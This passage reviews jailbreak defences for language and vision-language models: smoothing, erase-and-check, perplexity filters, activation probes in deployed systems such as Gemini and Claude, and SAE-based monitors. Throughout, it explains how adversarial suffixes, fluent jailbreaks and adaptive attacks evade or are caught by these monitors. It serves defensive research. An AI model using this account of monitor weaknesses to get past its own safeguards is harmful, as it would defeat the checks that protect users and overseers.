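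The vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With ten copies and an α of 80%, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With an α of 30%, it succeeds only 15% of the time, which is worse than answering one edited copy. A readable jailbreak usually keeps its meaning after a few typos, so the guarantee's assumption doesn't hold for it. On Vicuna and GPT-4, the defence still halved the success rate of PAIR, a method in which a language model writes fluent attacks.

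This protection requires the model to answer every prompt N times, including those from ordinary users, and the random typos make its answers less accurate. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computation, because GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. However, an attacker can reuse a universal suffix, while the operator has to generate the extra answers for every prompt.

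### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence whose guarantee doesn't require the suffix to be fragile. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

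If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these shortened versions is the original request. A filter that recognises the original will therefore catch the attack, whatever the suffix contains. The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests with no suffix, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. Without the erasing, a 12-token GCG suffix could reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

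The guarantee doesn't cover longer suffixes or harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise. It also becomes expensive if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a 20-token prompt and at most six erased tokens, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

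In tests with DistilBERT, checking for up to six adversarial tokens scattered through a prompt took 28 seconds per prompt. For adversarial suffixes, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions took less than 0.03 seconds and still caught over 90% of GCG attacks, but random checking doesn't guarantee detection.

Each version checked also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions independently, checking 21 versions would flag 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured only 2% to 3%, so most of the errors must fall on versions of the same few prompts. But erasing words can make a harmless request look dangerous, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill a". If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, even a 2% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in 200 was real.

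### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In later tests too, perplexity filters worked mainly against gibberish. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found the filter effective only against GCG among the attacks it compared. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) found it the best defence against GCG but useless against PAIR. In the tests on Gemini, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against a readable one. A newer detector, described in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, flags individual suspicious tokens, taking their neighbours into account, so it could show an operator which part of a prompt is odd.

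Erase-and-check blocks a wider range of attacks, but evaluations differ on how much it reduces the model's helpfulness. The 2025 comparison called it the most solid defence and found that none of the defences substantially increased refusals on 100 harmless requests to Vicuna and Llama 2. The 2026 comparison found that it made the model much less helpful. The reduction probably depends on the safety filter and on how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

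In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against nine jailbreak attacks on two small open models. They report that how well a defence works depends heavily on the model and the attack, and that defences can make a model refuse many more harmless requests, give less useful answers and respond more slowly. In AI agents, a defence can also block an unsafe final reply but leave the agent's planning, memory or use of tools compromised.

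Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested these defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights, using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The table shows the average success rate and the rates for Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, the only two models that complied with any of these prompts when undefended:

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
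|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that none of the defences protects consistently and that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful. The perplexity filter flagged nothing at any of five thresholds, so it can't have changed any replies, yet the attack success rate on Phi-4 was 13 points lower with the filter than without it. That difference must come from random variation in the replies, the judging or some other difference between the runs. The 14-point increase with SmoothLLM could have the same cause.

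The model mattered more than the defence, so an attack's success rate with a defence means little unless the study also reports the rate without it.

### Compressing and denoising images

An operator can process a picture to remove the noise in it, though perplexity has no direct equivalent for such noise. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, represents each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. This can erase faint noise, along with some real detail. A denoiser is a network trained to reconstruct clean pictures from noisy ones.

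Neither method distinguishes an attack from ordinary detail, and an attacker can look for noise that survives the processing. Reviewing earlier work on images, Jain and colleagues report that such defences often succeed at first because they interfere with the attacker's gradients, but attackers with full access can adapt their search. They mention one 2022 defence that was still unbroken in 2023, possibly only because attacking it took too much computing.

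### A guarantee against small changes

Randomised smoothing, the method that inspired SmoothLLM, adds noise instead of removing it. It classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change to the picture the method can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

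Let the colour values run from 0 to 1, and let the random noise have a standard deviation of σ. Suppose that the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change to the picture shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the certified radius is

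0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

An attack shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the attack's length. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so heavily that the label probabilities can't change much. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and the attack points straight at it. A change of length 1 would then reduce the top label's probability from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 would reduce it to 50%. The proof holds for any classifier, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the adversarial suffix being fragile.

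The certified changes are much smaller than those in most of the image attacks. A change of 16/255 to every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel picture has a length of

16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24

which is about 21 times the certified radius. If an attacker spread a change of length 1.16 evenly over the picture, each value would move by less than one step out of 255. Certifying a length of 24 at the same probabilities would require a σ of about 10.5, or more than ten times the full range from black to white, and nothing of the picture would remain visible.

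More confident predictions don't help much either, because the operator has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, the operator could be 99.9% sure that that label's probability was above 99.99%. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of only about 1.9.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often a smoothed ImageNet classifier was both correct and certified, using the best noise level they found for each radius:

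| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The theorem doesn't guarantee that larger attacks will fail, but smoothing may still stop some of them. An operator would have to test this.

The classifier also has to recognise very noisy pictures, which normally means training it on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid training the classifier from scratch. Here, a denoiser cleans each noisy copy before an existing classifier labels it. The guarantee is harder to apply to a vision-language model because two descriptions of the same picture rarely match word for word. The operator would have to define which answers count as the same before taking a vote.

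### LAMP and defences against repeated queries

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) tested a universal perturbation against two existing defences. The attack targets vision-language models that receive several pictures at once. The attacker adds fixed noise patterns to only some of the pictures, normally two, with a budget of 12/255. The attacker searches for patterns that draw the model's attention away from the unaltered pictures and text, and so doesn't need to control every picture.

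The researchers optimised the patterns on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, and tested them on seven models and five collections of questions. With the patterns added, the models answered 75.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 56.3% under the best earlier attacks. These error rates measure disruption and may include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.

The tests of the defences used Mantis-CLIP itself and a collection of 217 questions:

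| Defence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| Random noise added to each input | 70.2% |
| Blacklight, which detects malicious queries | 69.2% |

The differences are about seven and nine questions, which is within the range of chance. Ishmam and colleagues conclude that LAMP remains robust, but both defences target attackers who send the model many queries to find out which changes help. The random noise makes the answers less reliable, and Blacklight tries to detect the queries. LAMP's patterns are finished before the attacker contacts the target, so there is no search to disrupt or detect.

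Faint random noise also does little to cancel a finished pattern, because its effects mostly average out. Randomised smoothing uses much stronger noise.

The paper also compares LAMP with an earlier attack that succeeded 56.3% of the time with the random noise and 20.2% with Blacklight. The comparison is unreliable because the paper attributes these figures to X-Transfer in one place and to a different attack in another. The researchers left out PatchCleanser, a defence with a guarantee against visible patches, because LAMP's noise covers the whole picture. They didn't test compression, denoising or randomised smoothing, which act on the noise itself and would better test whether LAMP's patterns survive input processing.

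## Monitoring and constraining internal features

A developer who has a model's weights can defend it using its internal activations, which filters that inspect or alter inputs don't use. The developer can monitor the activations and raise an alarm when a suspicious feature appears, or change the model's computation so that noise has less effect on the answer. Changing the computation affects every answer, including those to harmless questions, while a monitor has no effect on answers unless it raises an alarm.

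### How an activation monitor works

Most monitors of this kind are probes that a developer has trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If w is the probe's vector of weights and a prompt's n tokens have activations x₁ to xₙ, the simplest score is the average

(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that this average works badly on long prompts. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and an attacker places it among 9,980 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for the harmless code alone, so the request goes undetected. Using the highest token score instead would give 5 and reveal the request, but a long harmless prompt has many tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scored that high, independently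 of the others, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

The researchers' compromise is to average over windows of ten tokens and use the highest window. They trained their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The table compares three simpler probes with the windowed one, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading each prompt and judging it in words:

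| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, requests disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
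| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The known jailbreaks include GCG-style suffixes, but the results don't show them separately. The windowed probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than the language model did, but about twice as many of the disguised requests. A probe can therefore be very good at catching familiar attacks without reliably detecting harmful intent in general.

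To turn the score into a decision, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of prompts. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. The penalty is heavy because attacks are rare, which is also why most alarms from a perplexity filter are false.

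A language model can check the prompts that a probe is unsure about. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model because it reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

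### Probes in deployed systems

Google reports that these findings informed the probes it uses in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic published more detail about a complete system designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads all of the model's layers while the model writes its answer.

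Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge it before it ends. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% verdict on that shared opening. The researchers therefore weight each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation is expensive. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single odd token from setting off the alarm, which matters if noise or gibberish makes a feature spike briefly.

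With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded despite the probe in a test on about 7,000 conversations from earlier attack tests. A separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, did only slightly better. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

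In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then gives the two scores about equal weight. The researchers ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a language model on all traffic.

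The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original 2025 system, but its updated version of that system refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the probe was added. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were justified. At 0.05%, the system refuses five conversations in 10,000. If one in 10,000 were an attack, at least four of those five would be harmless.

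People paid to attack the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight test questions in enough detail, which shows that serious weaknesses are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of the four systems they compared, but a single discovery is too little evidence to show that this system has fewer serious weaknesses than the others. At the discovery rate for the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, with a 12% chance of one or none.

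OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the system pauses the text it is sending to the user if the activations suggest that harmful content may follow. A separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. On deliberately difficult tests, the full monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. These figures don't measure the activation classifiers' own contribution, and OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate alongside them.

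OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, partly with optimisation. The best one let the model solve 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts as they worked, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built on these safeguards for its next model and warns that they may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

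Academic results also suggest that probes work best as a first stage of monitoring. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on artificial examples to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. An online summary, *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, reports that the probes caught about 43% of these conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. A language model with 70 billion weights caught about 55% but needed roughly a million times as much computation. Adding 256 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised the probe's AUC from 0.91 to above 0.97, better than the language model's. An operator can therefore improve a probe with a few hundred labelled examples, provided that they resemble future traffic.

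A monitor is useful only if it catches requests that the model would otherwise answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that monitors reading a model's representation of harm do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison is demanding because a probe can score well by flagging requests that the model would refuse anyway. Anthropic's test avoids this problem by excluding conversations where the model refused.

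Monitors generally do worse against attackers who optimise against them, and Kramár and colleagues say that their own techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### SAE features as detectors

A developer can also build a monitor from an SAE. The simplest version finds the feature that best separates labelled examples and sets a threshold on its strength. Another version trains a classifier on many features, as Suresh and colleagues did to predict hallucinations. Unlike an ordinary probe, these monitors use features that come with labels, which an operator can use to see why the monitor raised an alert.

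However, a label describes the text that activates a feature, and the feature may not activate on all text that fits the label. A "harmful request" feature might respond only to harmful requests but miss half of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 snippets of text that activate it and asked the model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new snippets that also activate it.

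One study examined an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features responded reliably to new snippets written by a language model, but some with clear meanings did not. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new snippets, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the snippets that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor writing by the language model doesn't explain the failures.

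With only ten snippets per feature, chance may explain some of the 82 cases. A feature that normally responds 70% of the time would respond to five or fewer of ten snippets in about 15% of tests, but to two or fewer in only about 0.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23 worst features. The researchers also left out 79% of the features in SAEs of this size because they were too rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened text, so the true share of unreliable features could be higher.

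Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. A "mathematics" feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead, which lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty. A larger SAE can therefore give a monitor more precise labels, but each label can miss more of the texts it should cover. The study found these misses in ordinary text, with no attacker involved. An attacker can cause more of them, since Li and colleagues could switch off about 90% of selected features by changing one token.

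*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared SAE features with directions built for a chosen concept. The comparison covered ten language models, with 70 million to 9 billion weights, and 15 tasks, such as telling masculine from feminine pronouns or recognising a language. One method of building a direction takes pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "he" and "she" in the same context, and averages the differences between their activations. Another averages the differences between gradients, which show how the activations or weights would have to change to make each word more likely.

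The researchers scored each direction in two ways. The detection score was the worst result on several tests, including how well the direction separated the concept from neutral text and from its closest alternative. The intervention score was the average change in the probability of the target word when they strengthened or weakened the direction. They allowed only interventions that left the model's general ability to predict text almost intact.

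The average difference in activations gave the best detection, and the gradient methods gave the strongest interventions. SAE features had the lowest average intervention score, 0.050. Choosing them from the activations just before the target word raised the score to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods.

The comparison used only one SAE feature per concept, though a combination of features might have done better, and the tests included no attacks. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who knows what to look for should train a probe and use SAE features mainly to explain or explore what the probe detects.

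A monitor trained only to recognise a concept in a model's activations could miss an attack that uses gradients. Activations show which concepts are present, while gradients show which changes would affect the output. An attacker who uses gradients to produce a chosen output may therefore push the model along directions that affect its behaviour but are poor indicators of the concept in ordinary text. A developer could look for such gaps by measuring how far a known attack moves the activations along the directions that indicate the concept and along those that affect the output.

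### An alarm for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor with one alarm per concept needs a list of concepts to watch. Noise can evade it by changing the model's answer through features unrelated to those concepts, or through the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture. False alarms also add up, so 50 independent alarms that each flag 0.1% of harmless prompts together flag nearly 5%.

The developer could instead use a single detector for activations that look unlike normal ones. It could measure how badly a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activation, count the active features, or check how much they overlap with the features active on ordinary text. None of these checks requires knowing what the attacker wants.

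Some evidence suggests that gibberish would stand out. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026), attack suffixes shared far more of their most active SAE features with one another than with random text. In the appendix, however, random texts overlapped with one another almost as much (0.33) as the suffixes did (0.36), which weakens the paper's claim that attacks converge on an unusual set of shared features. The result is still encouraging for a detector, because the suffixes and the random texts form two distinct groups.

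A real service would also receive code, tables, rare languages and misspelt questions, which could look just as unfamiliar as an adversarial suffix. In an experiment by Suresh and colleagues, scrambling ordinary text more than doubled the number of active features, although scrambled text isn't an attack. In the image classifier that Gorton and Lewis studied, a repeated gradient attack nearly tripled the number of active features, but a one-step attack barely changed it. An alarm based on that number would therefore miss some noise and flag some honest users. It would also miss readable jailbreaks, because their language is familiar.

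For text, an unfamiliar-input alarm may add little to a perplexity filter, which detects much the same strangeness at a similar risk of false alarms. It could be more valuable for images, which have no direct equivalent of perplexity. None of these studies compares it with concept alarms at the same false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear whether it works better overall. Its most promising use is to select inputs for a second check, because unfamiliarity is not in itself a reason to refuse.

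### Routing activations through an SAE

The second kind of defence doesn't need an alarm. Saiyed and colleagues insert an SAE into the model at one layer. If h is the residual stream at that layer, later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction

ĥ = decoder(encoder(h))

and never see h itself. Anything that the SAE's features can't express is lost, whether it comes from noise or from a normal prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and gradients still pass through the SAE, so an attacker with full access can include it in the search.

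The researchers tested six open models on about 218 harmful requests each. For every model, they ran GCG and the gradient-free BEAST against the undefended version, then separately against the version with the SAE. With GCG, the median success rate across the models was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. With BEAST, the two medians were 19.35% and 9.7%. (The detailed GCG results give slightly different medians of 53.2% and 20.0%.)

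These medians leave out how often the models complied with no suffix at all. The table gives the success rates for plain requests and GCG suffixes:

| Model | No SAE, plain request | No SAE, GCG | SAE, plain request | SAE, GCG made without the SAE | SAE, GCG made through the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
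| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On average, GCG raised compliance by about 28 percentage points without the SAE and by about 7 with it, so the defence reduces the effect of the suffix. But the SAE also lowered compliance with plain requests from 30.9% to 16.0%, which accounts for part of the lower success rate under attack.

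The BEAST result is much weaker evidence about the defence, because the attack didn't work even on models without the SAE. On those models, the average success rate was about 20% with a BEAST suffix and 31% without one, so the suffixes made them less likely to comply.

How well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it also depends on the model. On Gemma 2 9B, optimising suffixes through the SAE raised the attack's success rate from 9.2% to 38.1%, which is about half the rate without any defence. On both Llama models, suffixes optimised this way did worse than a plain request, which shows that the search failed. The models are still no safer than they are against plain requests, because an attacker could always leave the suffix out.

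Saiyed and colleagues found that adding the SAE to Llama 3.1 8B raised the average cosine similarity between gradients at successive search steps from 0.50 to 0.80 and left the search with a 31% higher final loss. They suggest that the search struggles because the SAE leaves the attacker fewer useful directions, so the search keeps moving in the same direction without making progress. They also tripled the number of search steps for 50 requests. Suffixes made without the SAE did no better against the defended models, but suffixes made through the SAE did better against the undefended models, with success on Llama rising from 24% to 64%. The paper doesn't report how well the longer search through the SAE worked against the defended model itself, which is the most relevant result.

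### Sparsity, layers and ordinary performance

The defence depends on how much the SAE removes. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared SAEs that use different numbers of features per token, using suffixes optimised on the undefended model:

| Average number of active features | Success of transferred suffixes |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

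An SAE with only 11 active features approximates each activation very roughly, so it discards more of the suffix's effect, and it should also discard more of what the model needs for ordinary work. These results cover only suffixes made without the SAE, so they don't show whether using fewer features also helps against an attacker who optimises through the SAE.

The SAE also blocked more attacks at earlier layers. On the same model, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. By a late layer, the suffix may already have changed the activations in ways that the SAE's features can express. But the SAE's reconstruction can also damage the model's safety training. With the SAE at layer 5, the model complied with 12.2% of plain harmful requests, compared with 1.8% in the main experiment at layer 19. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate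 for plain requests was 23.9% with the SAE at layer 27, compared with 18.8% without an SAE.

Saiyed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, but without an attack they measure only compliance with harmful requests, not performance on exam questions, coding or other normal tasks. Some loss on such tasks is likely, because the SAE's reconstruction is approximate, and the paper cites earlier work showing that reconstruction errors can change a model's behaviour. A damaged model might also look safer because it writes harmful answers too poorly for a judge to count them. By contrast, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their attention-based defence on exam questions and found only a small loss.

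### Fragile readings and a useful bottleneck

An attacker can easily disturb an SAE's features, yet putting the SAE inside the model makes attacks harder. These results are consistent because the attacks have different goals. Li and colleagues tested disruption, which only requires changing which features are active, and many different tokens can do that. A jailbreak requires injection, meaning it has to change the features in a way that later layers turn into a harmful answer.

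The tests also differ in how much small changes matter. A feature that rises from 0 to 0.01 counts as switched on in Li and colleagues' test, and could mislead a monitor that looks only at which features are active. When the SAE is part of the computation, the same change adds 0.01 times the feature's direction to the reconstruction, which is unlikely to affect the model's answer.

An SAE used as a monitor also leaves the original activation untouched, so an attack can bypass its features. When the SAE is in the model's path, the attack has to work through those features. A suffix made for the undefended model may have relied on small changes spread across many directions, most of which the SAE removes. An attacker who optimises through the SAE can search for changes that survive, and the results on the Gemma models show that these often exist. The features can therefore still be manipulated,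 but the suffix has to change them in a more specific way.

It is less certain that the protection depends on what the features mean. Any compression that discards part of the activation might block transferred suffixes, and Saiyed and colleagues report no comparison with other compression methods. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would be a suitable control, because they reconstruct activations nearly as well as fully trained ones. If these SAEs blocked as many attacks with the same loss of ordinary performance, the defence would work by removing detail, whether or not the features correspond to concepts.
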